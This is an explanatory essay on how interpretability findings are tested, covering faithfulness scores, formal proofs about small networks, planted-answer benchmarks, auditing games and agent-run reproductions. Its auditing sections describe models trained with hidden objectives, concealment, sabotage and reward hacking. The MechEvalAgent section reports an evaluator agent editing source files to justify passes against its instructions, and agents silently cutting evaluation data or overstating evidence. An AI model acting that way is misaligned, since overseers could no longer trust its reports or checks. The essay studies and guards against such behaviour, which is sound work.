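F = −average over prompts of Σ p_model(w) × log(p_model(w) / p_circuit(w)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so a score closer to zero is better.

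Researchers can replace the signals from the rest of the network with signals from another prompt (resampling), average signals, or zeros. The circuit's components then compute with inputs they might never receive in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They suspected that some circuits score well only because they happen to work with the replacements.

The independent measure was Q, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. For the year-comparison task, the measure was the number of correct answers instead. Q is always computed with resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher faithfulness score. Both circuits in a pair are the same size, so neither can score higher just by keeping more of the network.

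Geng and colleagues ran four automated search methods on four previously studied tasks, including ones on indirect objects and acronyms. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs that the faithfulness score misranks and the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from following the score in those pairs.

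| Search method | Resampling | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Guessing would be wrong for about half of the pairs, so the score is informative. With zeros, the score was not much better than guessing, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to avoid zeros in GPT-2 small. Some of the increase in errors is expected, though, because Q also uses resampling and so is most similar to the test in the first column.

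Most of the errors under resampling were small. Geng and colleagues measured Q on 100 prompts, each with replacement signals from three other prompts. On the indirect-object task, one percentage point is therefore 3 answers out of 300, and two circuits one point apart could easily swap ranks on another set of prompts.

Some disagreement between the two measures is also reasonable. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and a second gives 0.90 and 0.10. The first is much closer to the model, with a divergence of 0.002 against 0.47, but only the second favors "Mary", as the model does. If this happened often, Geng and colleagues would call the pair misranked, although many researchers would consider the first circuit the better copy. They acknowledge that a small change in probability can flip an answer.

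Neither point explains the larger errors. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping parts of the published ones for other parts of the network. Under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on the four tasks led to a loss of at least 5 percentage points. With zeros, the average loss for misranked pairs on the year-comparison task was 25.5 points. Two other common faithfulness scores produced errors at similar rates, often on the same pairs.

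### Restoring the model's own signals

If the replacement signals cause the errors, restoring some of the original signals should correct the errors. Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which Q differed by at least half a point and the error appeared on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 ways of restoring some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They counted a correction only if it also worked on the second set of prompts, which they had not used in the search.

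This reversed 96 of the 100 errors. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the restorable groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough. So even signals from real sentences can cause a circuit to make errors when they come from the wrong sentence.

This is good evidence that the replacements contributed to these errors. But a search with 50 attempts has many chances to succeed, and the result would be weaker evidence if the same search could turn correct rankings into wrong ones just as easily. Restoration also can't replace faithfulness as a check, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit should have computed itself.

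### What the held-out answers can show

A low Q is evidence that a circuit does not explain the behaviour, because the circuit fails to reproduce what the model does on new prompts. Q also falls, as it should, when a good circuit is damaged. The published indirect-object circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of answers, and replacing three-quarters of its connections reduced agreement to 48% on average.

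A high Q is much weaker evidence about the mechanism, because two circuits can produce the same answers in different ways. Ten of Geng and colleagues' test models had a known mechanism built in. In one of them, that mechanism had a Q of 97.8%, while 30 different circuits found by EAP-IG averaged 100%. Choosing the circuit with the highest Q would have missed the built-in mechanism.

Q shares the weakness that Geng and colleagues found in faithfulness, because it also runs the circuit with the model's other signals replaced. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gives the same answer as its model only 34% of the time. Q alone can't show whether the circuit is missing something important or depends on signals that resampling disrupts. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only to have found errors in ranking circuits by behaviour, and don't say which circuit in a pair is closer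 to the model's real mechanism.

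## Proofs about small networks: how near interpretability comes to a formal checker

A faithfulness score covers only the prompts tested. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, including rare ones that a sample would miss, and a machine can check it. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) hopes that formal proofs will let people supervise AI work on complex arguments by reading only the short statement of each result. But for explanations of neural networks, writing that statement is the hard part.

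### Turning "this head copies names" into a theorem

A network's weights are numbers and its output is arithmetic on them, so in principle Lean can check any precise claim about a network. "Head 9.9 copies names" isn't precise until somebody decides which texts the claim covers, how much attention the head must give to a name, how far the name's score must rise, and which signals to feed in from the rest of the network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, treats such choices as part of the claim, so different choices give different theorems.

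Many of these theorems would be false or uninteresting. The name movers give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average, so the claim that head 9.9 gives the right name more than half its attention in every such sentence is probably false, because one exception would refute it. The claim that it does so in at least 70% of these 1,000 sentences may well be true, but anyone can check that by running the model on them. We would not learn from either claim that the head also copies letters in acronyms.

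Mathematicians can also formalise a conjecture incorrectly, but they can usually agree on its intended meaning and check the formal statement against that. Interpretability researchers have no agreed meaning of "copies" to use for such a check.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by proving a lower bound on the network's accuracy, which is easy to define. The paper uses the explanation of how the network works to shorten the proof, but the explanation does not appear in the theorem.

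Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number b, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy is at least b for any weights. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and the bound's tightness by b divided by the true accuracy. A program that always outputs 0 gives a valid but useless bound. Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound, but takes the longest and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than this brute-force check and almost as tight.

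Gross and colleagues tried this on a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. Their main networks read four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no MLP block. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

All 151 networks work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 40, 39, 39, 39, the head gives the 40 about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) = 53% of its attention. Given 40, 30, 20, 10, it gives the 40 nearly all of its attention.

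The first shortcut works because a head outputs a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of different smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them would alone. To show that the network is right on 10, 25, 50, 30, the program checks simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 25, 25, 50, 30. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers and use more of the explanation to bound everything else.

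| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Of these, 100 were variants of the shortest kind, and some of those variants guaranteed almost nothing. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. But among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, as they should be if tightness measures an explanation's quality.

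The proofs save much more computing as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on other versions of the task. For inputs of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3, while the proof based on three numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

### Why small errors add up

The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern in the product, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and seems to do nothing useful, but a proof still has to show that it is harmless on every input.

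Multiplying out the matrices would show how large the noise is, but it makes the proof longer. Simplifying each matrix separately gives a shorter proof, but the bound must then allow for the four leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. Adjacent matrices share a dimension of width 32, so each entry of the final product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term has size e and a random sign, the sum will typically be about √32,768 × e, or 181e. If all the signs agree, it is 32,768e, which is 181 times as large. Gross and colleagues found that their worst-case estimate was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so their bound was trivial.

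In larger networks, errors can compound from layer to layer. Jason Gross said on episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that nonlinear steps make this much worse, because the proof must consider all the ways they might interact. MLP blocks contain many such steps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) made some progress on small networks that add numbers as on a clock face. An earlier explanation had only listed what the MLP does for every input, which compresses nothing. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, and used this to bound its error with little computation.

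### Rival explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs have also helped with a dispute in which three teams gave different explanations of networks trained on group operations. In the main example, a network receives two reorderings of five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and concluded that neurons respond to families of reorderings, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that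 both teams had missed, and tried to turn the explanations into proofs:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats its closest rival in the idealised network.
3. Bound how much of that lead the real network's deviations could remove.
4. Count the inputs on which some lead must remain.

If the right answer leads by 8 points in the idealised network, and the real network's deviations from it can remove at most 5, the real network must also be right. The lead is the same for all 14,400 inputs in Wu and colleagues' idealised network, so one run is enough for the second step.

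The researchers trained 100 networks. The proof based on their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and took about a third as long as brute force. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, and inspection showed that many of those networks deviated from the explanation. The proof based on families of reorderings guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

The usual tests had not exposed this weakness. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results again favored the explanation.

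A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they translated their rivals' explanation into a proof, and that such a translation is "itself informal, by necessity". When a proof succeeds, though, its bound holds however the researchers arrived at it.

### Larger models, narrower claims

Since then, researchers have analyzed larger models mostly by proving less about them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits in image classifiers. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network so existing verification software can bound the difference between the two outputs. The software can prove that the circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a small region around an example. It can also prove this for a continuous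 range of replacements for the signals from outside the circuit, whereas ordinary faithfulness tests try only a few. In their experiments, circuits found by sampling failed under even tiny changes to the input.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to proving a claim about a single head. In the circuit for indirect objects, heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small detect that a name has occurred twice. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove, for 60 sentences, that each head's main target stays the same when the numbers representing the words shift slightly. With the smallest shift, they succeeded on every sentence for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1, a difference that ordinary inspection would not reveal. With a shift four times as large, the proofs failed for both heads. Even that shift is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest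 other word, so the guarantee doesn't cover sentences with different words.

The same team also applied the method to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The method took about 45 minutes per example and certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples suggested that the claim being checked might be true in up to 91%. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates one error term by sampling and adds a safety margin, so the certificates for later layers are not strict proofs.

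The largest model in this group of studies is Gemma 2 2B, with more than two billion parameters, and the proofs cover one layer at a time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves bounds on the error of sparse autoencoders when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Errors were larger in later layers. In one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder cut the proven bound by about 90%, but only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably survived the synonyms. Part of the reason may be GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of single-synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff have not yet been able to combine the proofs for individual layers into a guarantee for a whole model.

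Somani verified a complete circuit in a network the size of GPT-2 small, but had to rebuild the network first. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The best small circuit he could find in the trained network gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts, so it was not exact. For a nearly identical task with brackets, he got an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

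He then replaced an attention head with a short program. He had already removed from the network a normalisation step that is awkward to verify. The software took 67 seconds to verify that the resulting circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list and that its three connections are all necessary to it. The proof does not show that the network depends on this circuit. The network has a backup route, and it was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two heads originally selected for the task were removed.

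### What AI proof-writing could change

Gross told Filan that proofs could give automated interpretability a target that cannot be gamed. A language model's label for a neuron is hard to trust to any known degree, but a proved bound holds no matter who or what found it. The search for a proof can take any amount of time, because only the time needed to check the proof matters. Slides in Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) describe the aim as a trustworthy, automated pipeline for explanations in case artificial general intelligence arrived the next day.

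AI systems can now write research-level Lean proofs within a day, so writing proofs is much less of an obstacle than in 2024. Ladner and Althoff already used AI to formalise their proofs. But a better prover can't find a short proof if none exists, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's noise stays harmless. In March 2025 Gross did not expect proofs about deployed models unless developers trained the models to make proofs easier. AI has improved enormously since then, but his reason still applies because it was about the networks. AI may help more by retraining networks into a form that allows short proofs. Developers would then have to deploy the retrained version, because the guarantee would not cover the original.

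A more basic objection is that a bound on behaviour does not show which explanation is right. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₂. It combines its parts with XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One part computes x₂, two compute x₁, and two compute x₁ XOR x₂. The first part alone gives the right output on every input. So does either copy of x₁ combined with either copy of x₁ XOR x₂, because the two x₁ terms cancel. That makes five circuits, all perfectly accurate and none with an unnecessary part. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the same point about formal methods in general, which certify what a model or circuit does without identifying a unique true circuit.

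Preferring shorter proofs would meet part of this objection. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on simplicity as well as accuracy, and this preference would favour the one-part circuit. It would not help to choose among the four two-part circuits. A good score also does not support every part of an explanation. In Max-of-4, the proof that guaranteed 95.3% needed only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to one number, so somebody who had never noticed that attention increases with the size of the number could have written it. The shorter proofs use much more of the explanation, but guarantee 70% at best.

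This matters less if people want the guarantee itself, for instance that a model never gives instructions for making a bomb, though they would still have to define a dangerous answer formally. Gross suggested a rough substitute, such as proving that a second model would not flag any of the first model's answers to inputs up to a certain length. Filan objected that an answer can look safe without being safe. Gross replied that a short enough proof would show why the answers pass, and people could then judge whether the reason was good. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a large language model.

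## Hidden answers and stated confidence: what to take from structure prediction

Biologists judge how far to trust AlphaFold from CASP's blind tests and from the model's own confidence score, pLDDT. A similar blind test for interpretability would need networks whose mechanisms the organisers know and the entrants don't. Nobody can look up how a trained language model works, so researchers have built networks with planted answers, meaning mechanisms or behaviours they chose in advance.

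### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. Its main example calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The program marks each letter as x or not x, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles it in six steps.

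1. It draws a graph of the operations and how they depend on one another.
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce.
3. It turns each operation into a component. Operations on a single position become MLP blocks, and operations that gather information from several positions become attention heads.
4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
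5. It gives every variable its own directions in the network's activations.
6. It writes out the weights.

In the finished network, an MLP block marks the x's and an attention head averages the marks. Such networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and their variables never overlap, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into shared directions, so an interpretability method that works on one kind may fail on the other.

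*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gets closer to real networks by training a new network to use the compiled network's mechanism. The training relies on activation patching. Suppose the new network reads "xacx", but the training program replaces the output of the network's marking block with that block's output on "aacx". The marks are now 0, 0, 0, 1, so the network should answer 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives that answer.

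The network could still compute part of its answer outside the planned mechanism, so the training program also patches components there and penalises the network if the answer changes. Training continues until the network passes both tests on every validation input, which usually takes one to eight hours on one graphics processor. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

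Researchers have already used these networks to compare methods of finding circuits. An earlier evaluation found little difference between ACDC and another search method, subnetwork probing, but on 16 of the networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better.

### Can an agent recover the planted roles?

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces AgenticInterpBench, a test built from 84 of these networks. The researchers matched each of the 163 circuit components to the part of the program it carries out. An agent receives the list of components and a few example inputs and outputs. It must tag each component with one of five roles, describe the role in words, and say what task the network performs.

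The researchers also built an agent for this, HYVE, which studies one component at a time. HYVE inspects the component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs an experiment that intervenes on the component. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE tries again, making at most three attempts in total. The table shows its results with four language models.

| Model running HYVE | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
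|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because three of the tags apply only to MLP blocks and the other two only to attention heads. An agent that ran no experiments and simply called every MLP block a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator" would tag 104 of the 163 components (64%) correctly.

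An agent can also guess the task from the examples. The researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and it identified the task as often as HYVE did with the same model. In 4 cases it never loaded the network, and in another 12 it observed it without intervening.

Description quality is therefore the most informative score. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted. In the network that counts x's, HYVE correctly reported that the attention head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends more to the x's. The head attends equally to every position so far and averages the marks, so the description was only partly right.

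Most of the failures came after the first hypothesis. For 17 components, a researcher rated how well HYVE's hypotheses followed from its observations, and the three proprietary models each averaged 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored lower, from 1.24 for Claude to 1.71 for GPT-5.4, although the human raters often disagreed on these scores. One plan was to remove the averaging head and see whether the output changed, which would show that the head matters but not whether it prefers x's. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed.

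### Three-number addition in Llama-3-8B

The same researchers tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta that nobody had trained to contain a particular mechanism. They chose a published circuit for adding three numbers and ran their own experiments to work out the roles of ten components. Some were backups. Others seemed to push the output towards the right answer, but removing them made little difference.

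Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. It first proposed that one head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head did not reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by removing it together with the two main heads. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong.

Gemini got one of the ten components right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it treated a component's correlation with the answer as evidence that the model depends on that component. Gemini's descriptions of the planted circuits had been the best of the four models'. Ten components are too few to rank the four reliably, but such a large reversal suggests that success on planted circuits may not carry over to naturally trained models.

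### Withholding the test texts

Organisers can also run a blind test on a natural network by withholding the evaluation instead of the mechanism. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese or job postings, and asked them to find the feature that best represents it in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each of the 20 tasks had 131,072 candidate features. The agents could write their own texts and see which features responded, but they could not see the evaluation texts or the feature that experts had chosen.

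One score measures selectivity. It is based on A, the probability that the feature responds more strongly to a randomly chosen text that expresses the concept than to a randomly chosen control text. The score is 100 × (2A − 1), or zero if that is negative. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91 and the expert features scored 98.92, which correspond to A values of roughly 96% and 99%.

A separate steering score measures whether the feature affects what the model writes. The evaluator adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model answers 20 ordinary requests, and a language model grades how much of the concept appears. With a good Portuguese feature, a request for a short self-introduction gets a reply beginning "Olá! Eu sou". The score is the gain over the unmodified model or a random direction, whichever scores higher. The best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, and the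 expert features scored 57.75.

The comparison may favour the experts, because the benchmark's builders used the evaluation texts when they validated the expert features. This could explain some of the small gap in selectivity, but it is less likely to explain the much larger gap in steering.

The agents often designed good experiments. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded to sentences about cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and rejected it when it responded to those too. But in a Portuguese task, the same model ran the right test, misread the result, and submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English control (4.50) than to the Portuguese text (3.81).

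### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective or behaviour into a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would get a high score from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The training data described 52 fictional errors in these programs, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They also trained the model to keep its objective secret.

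Three of the four teams had access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and they found the objective after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. The successful teams all found the documents that described the fictional errors. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues showed that a simpler text search could have replaced it. The game therefore tested the teams' ability to find evidence in training data more than their ability to explain a mechanism.

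*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an investigator agent later solved the same game 13% of the time, and that the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.

One game gives little idea of how an agent would do on other models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the model. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

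Even 58% is generous, because the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Someone given the ten guesses would still have to work out which one to believe. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with only some of the models. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent did not work out that the model was writing code that passed only the given tests.

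False alarms matter too, so a good game includes harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, which made this test easier than the other games.

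### Where the comparison with CASP breaks down

CASP tests methods on real proteins, the same kind of object biologists will apply them to. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have fewer than two components on average, and each network does only one job. Gupta and colleagues reasonably treat their networks as a minimum standard. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work on one.

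The way researchers plant an answer also affects the results. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained until they passed every test. This might explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. If a benchmark used only one kind of model, the same agent could look good or bad depending on which kind it was.

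Even the organisers' answer may be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the planned circuit to zero, some of the networks' outputs changed. Zeroing is a crude intervention, so this may not mean much, but it might mean that some of the computation happens outside the circuit.

Secrecy should be easier to arrange. The InterpBench networks and their answers are public, so future language models may learn them in training, but organisers could write new programs for every round. Language models can help with this, as GPT-4 did with 26 of the existing programs. The new programs would also need to be unfamiliar, because an agent can use general knowledge to guess how a network sorts or counts.

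Entrants in CASP usually can't measure the protein themselves before the deadline, whereas entrants in an interpretability test have the network and can run almost any experiment they like. This suggests a test that needs no planted answer, in which the organisers could choose a natural model and keep a list of texts and interventions secret. Entrants would submit their explanations, someone else would use each one to predict the results, and the organisers would then run the experiments. A secret list that included acronyms would have caught the agent's mistake about head 9.9.

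Such a test would take its answers from measurements of a real model, as CASP takes its answers from measurements of real proteins. But it could not distinguish between two explanations that predict the same results for everything on the list, though a test with a planted mechanism sometimes can.

### A confidence score for explanations

The equivalent of pLDDT for explanations would be the agent's estimate, for each claim, of the probability that it will pass tests the agent has not seen. An agent might give 95% to "this head attends to the indirect object" and 40% to "it does so only for people". A reader could then use the first claim and check the second, much as a biologist keeps the high-confidence parts of a predicted structure.

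None of the agents described here reports calibrated confidence. HYVE's experiments end in "support" or "refute", with no probability. If three hypotheses fail, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, a label that at least warns readers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors had to state probabilities, but they classified only one of five models correctly at first and two of five later.

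Interpretability researchers could use hidden answers to calibrate such a confidence score, much as DeepMind used measured structures to train pLDDT. They could run an agent on many networks with planted mechanisms, grade its claims, and train a second model to predict the grades from the agent's record. The record would show which experiments the agent ran, whether its code worked, and how many hypotheses it abandoned.

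If only 70% of the claims marked 90% turn out to be right, researchers can correct the score to 70%. But calibration alone doesn't make scores useful. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims and 60 are right. If it gives every claim 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell which claims to check. If it instead gives 90% to 50 claims, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right, it is equally well calibrated and far more useful. A reader who accepts only the first group gets 45 correct claims and 5 wrong ones.

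The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The agent that always says 60% scores 0.24, and the agent that separates its claims scores 0.15.

Calibration needs many more planted answers than exist now. To know the accuracy of claims marked 90% to within about 3 percentage points, researchers would need roughly

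(1.96 / 0.03)² × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 384

independent claims at that level alone. AgenticInterpBench has 163 components in total, while DeepMind had over 10,000 protein chains on which to check pLDDT. Running HYVE costs only $0.40 to $1.76 per network with the proprietary models, so the number of planted networks is a tighter limit than the cost of the agent. Researchers would also have to repeat the calibration for each new agent, because a better model may make different mistakes.

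A larger collection would not remove the difference between planted and natural networks. With half credit for partly right descriptions, Claude's descriptions of the Llama-3-8B circuit scored 0.90 and Gemini's 0.20, while on the planted circuits they had scored 0.58 and 0.59. The graders differed and the Llama sample was small, but a confidence score calibrated only on the planted circuits would probably have been much too high for Gemini and too low for Claude. Secret interventions on natural models would be a better basis for calibration, because the agent would be tested on the same kind of network it is used on.

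## Controls and independent reruns: what to take from laboratories

A blind test measures how reliable an agent is on average. To decide whether to accept a particular finding, a reader can have someone repeat the experiment, or run the same method where it should find nothing. Laboratories routinely do both. Journals mostly depend on reviewers who read the paper but often lack the time or computing resources to run its code.

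### Reruns by MechEvalAgent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe a system that runs the code as well as reading the paper. MechEvalAgent is a group of agents built on Claude Code. They receive the researchers' plan, code and data along with the written report, and fill in a yes-or-no checklist on three topics:

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the results, and did the researchers do what they had planned?
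- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a rerun give results within 5% of the original? The same model does the rerun in a fresh session, without seeing the report.
- Generalisability: does the finding hold for at least one new model and one new input?

Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating known studies and half by working on open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers had produced the other ten.

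In one of the repeated studies, an agent looked for the circuit that completes acronyms and reported a correlation score of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the rerun used the whole dataset, as the instructions required. The human expert who checked the study found nothing wrong. The shortcut made the circuit look slightly worse than it was, but it could just as easily have made a weak circuit look good.

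Some errors were visible without a rerun. One agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis about the indirect-object circuit, although in its own test the circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly favored the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent reproduced the published conclusion from its training data.

The human experts used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. If the two had found failures independently of each other, the number that both missed would be about

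51 × 20 / 67 ≈ 15.

The real number is probably higher, because a failure that is hard for one to see is likely to be hard for the other.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on over 80% of checklist items, but an evaluator that passed every item would probably have agreed with them on at least three-quarters. MechEvalAgent itself passed about three-quarters of the items, and the experts recorded fewer failures than it did. The 67 failures out of 87 are better evidence that the system works.

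Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator could see only the report, or could read the code but not run it. These restricted evaluators marked too many items as failed. Access to the code also corrected a human mistake. One expert criticised an agent for switching to a different model without giving a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load.

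The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours for projects by human researchers. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human researcher's.

Three of the paper's authors served as the experts, and only one of them examined each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The same three judged whether MechEvalAgent's objections were sound. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but the failures vary in importance. The checklist counts a block of code that crashes or repeats another block as a failure, just like a result that a rerun can't reproduce.

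The evaluator was also biased toward passing the work it checked. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and the researchers had to restrict its access. An agent on the MIP* = RE project had similarly relaxed the list of permitted axioms. Whoever sets up a rerun therefore needs to keep the original files where the evaluator can't change them.

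### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan by the usual methods. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

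For interpretability, a network with random weights can take the place of the salmon. It has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing. If a method gives much the same result for both, that result is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this control to probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT, a 2018 language model, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Presumably the words in a review already reveal a lot about its tone, and enough of that information remains after passing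 through random layers.

The test gives a P value:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tested).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to get below the usual 5% threshold. A single random comparison can't give a p-value below 0.5, a limit that applies to studies such as *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), whose control used one random set of features. Adding random controls often takes little computation. Some, such as rotating the activations at one layer in a random direction, need only one extra run of the model.

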